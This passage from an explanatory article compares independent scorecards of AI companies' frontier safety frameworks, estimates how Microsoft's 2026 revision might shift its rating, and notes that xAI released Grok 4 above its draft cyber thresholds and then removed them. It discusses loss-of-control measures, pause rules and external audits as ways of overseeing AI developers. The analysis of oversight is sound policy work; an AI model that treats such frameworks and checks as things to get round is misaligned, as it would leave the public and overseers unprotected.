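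Reviewers disagree more when they assess more than the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and they attribute such differences to their own narrower focus. Meta made more explicit promises in its framework, but other reviewers also count safety research and the documents that companies publish with their models. Stein-Perlman last updated the scorecard in September 2025, so it doesn't cover Microsoft's revised framework or MAI-Thinking-1.

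### How the revision might change the score

The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so the 18% rating may be out of date. Applying the original criteria to the February 2026 version of Microsoft's framework suggests what should change.

| Criterion | Mark for February 2025 | Range | Likely effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 25% | 10–75% | Higher, with two risks added |
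| Has a method for modelling risks | 0% | 0–50% | Higher, with a new step for this |
| Describes thresholds for every risk | 25% | 10–50% | Lower, since the new risks have none |
| Has measures against loss of control | 5% | 0–30% | Little or none |
| Has a rule for pausing | 25% | 0–50% | None |
| Repeats its tests on a schedule | 75% | 0–100% | Lower, since the deeper assessment lost its fixed schedule |

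The change in the first row would affect Microsoft's total most. If adding loss of control and manipulation raised its mark for coverage to 75%, the total would rise by 2.5 points, three times the gain from doubling its mark for the pause rule. The missing thresholds would lower the total by only about 0.3 points if the mark for thresholds fell to 10%. Microsoft could therefore overtake Google DeepMind's 20% largely by adding the two risks to its framework, even if it didn't define when either becomes unacceptable.

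The revision addresses some of the reviewers' criticisms, but Microsoft attributes the changes to new laws and the European Code, not to the reviews.

### Promises and conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company can score well even if its thresholds are far too high. They also cannot tell whether a company does what it promises. A careless company can therefore outscore a careful one by writing a more thorough document.

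xAI shows how far conduct can depart from a text. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results. Someone who read only the final framework would have missed all of this.

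Independent auditors could find out whether Microsoft follows its framework. G42 promises an annual external audit of its compliance, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for this. They gave Microsoft 10% because it wrote about the value of learning from outsiders but made no concrete promise of an audit. In 2026 Microsoft strengthened its rules on bringing in outside testers. Those testers can examine a model, but that doesn't involve checking whether Microsoft screened the model when it should have, or whether anyone raised a concern that should have led to a pause.
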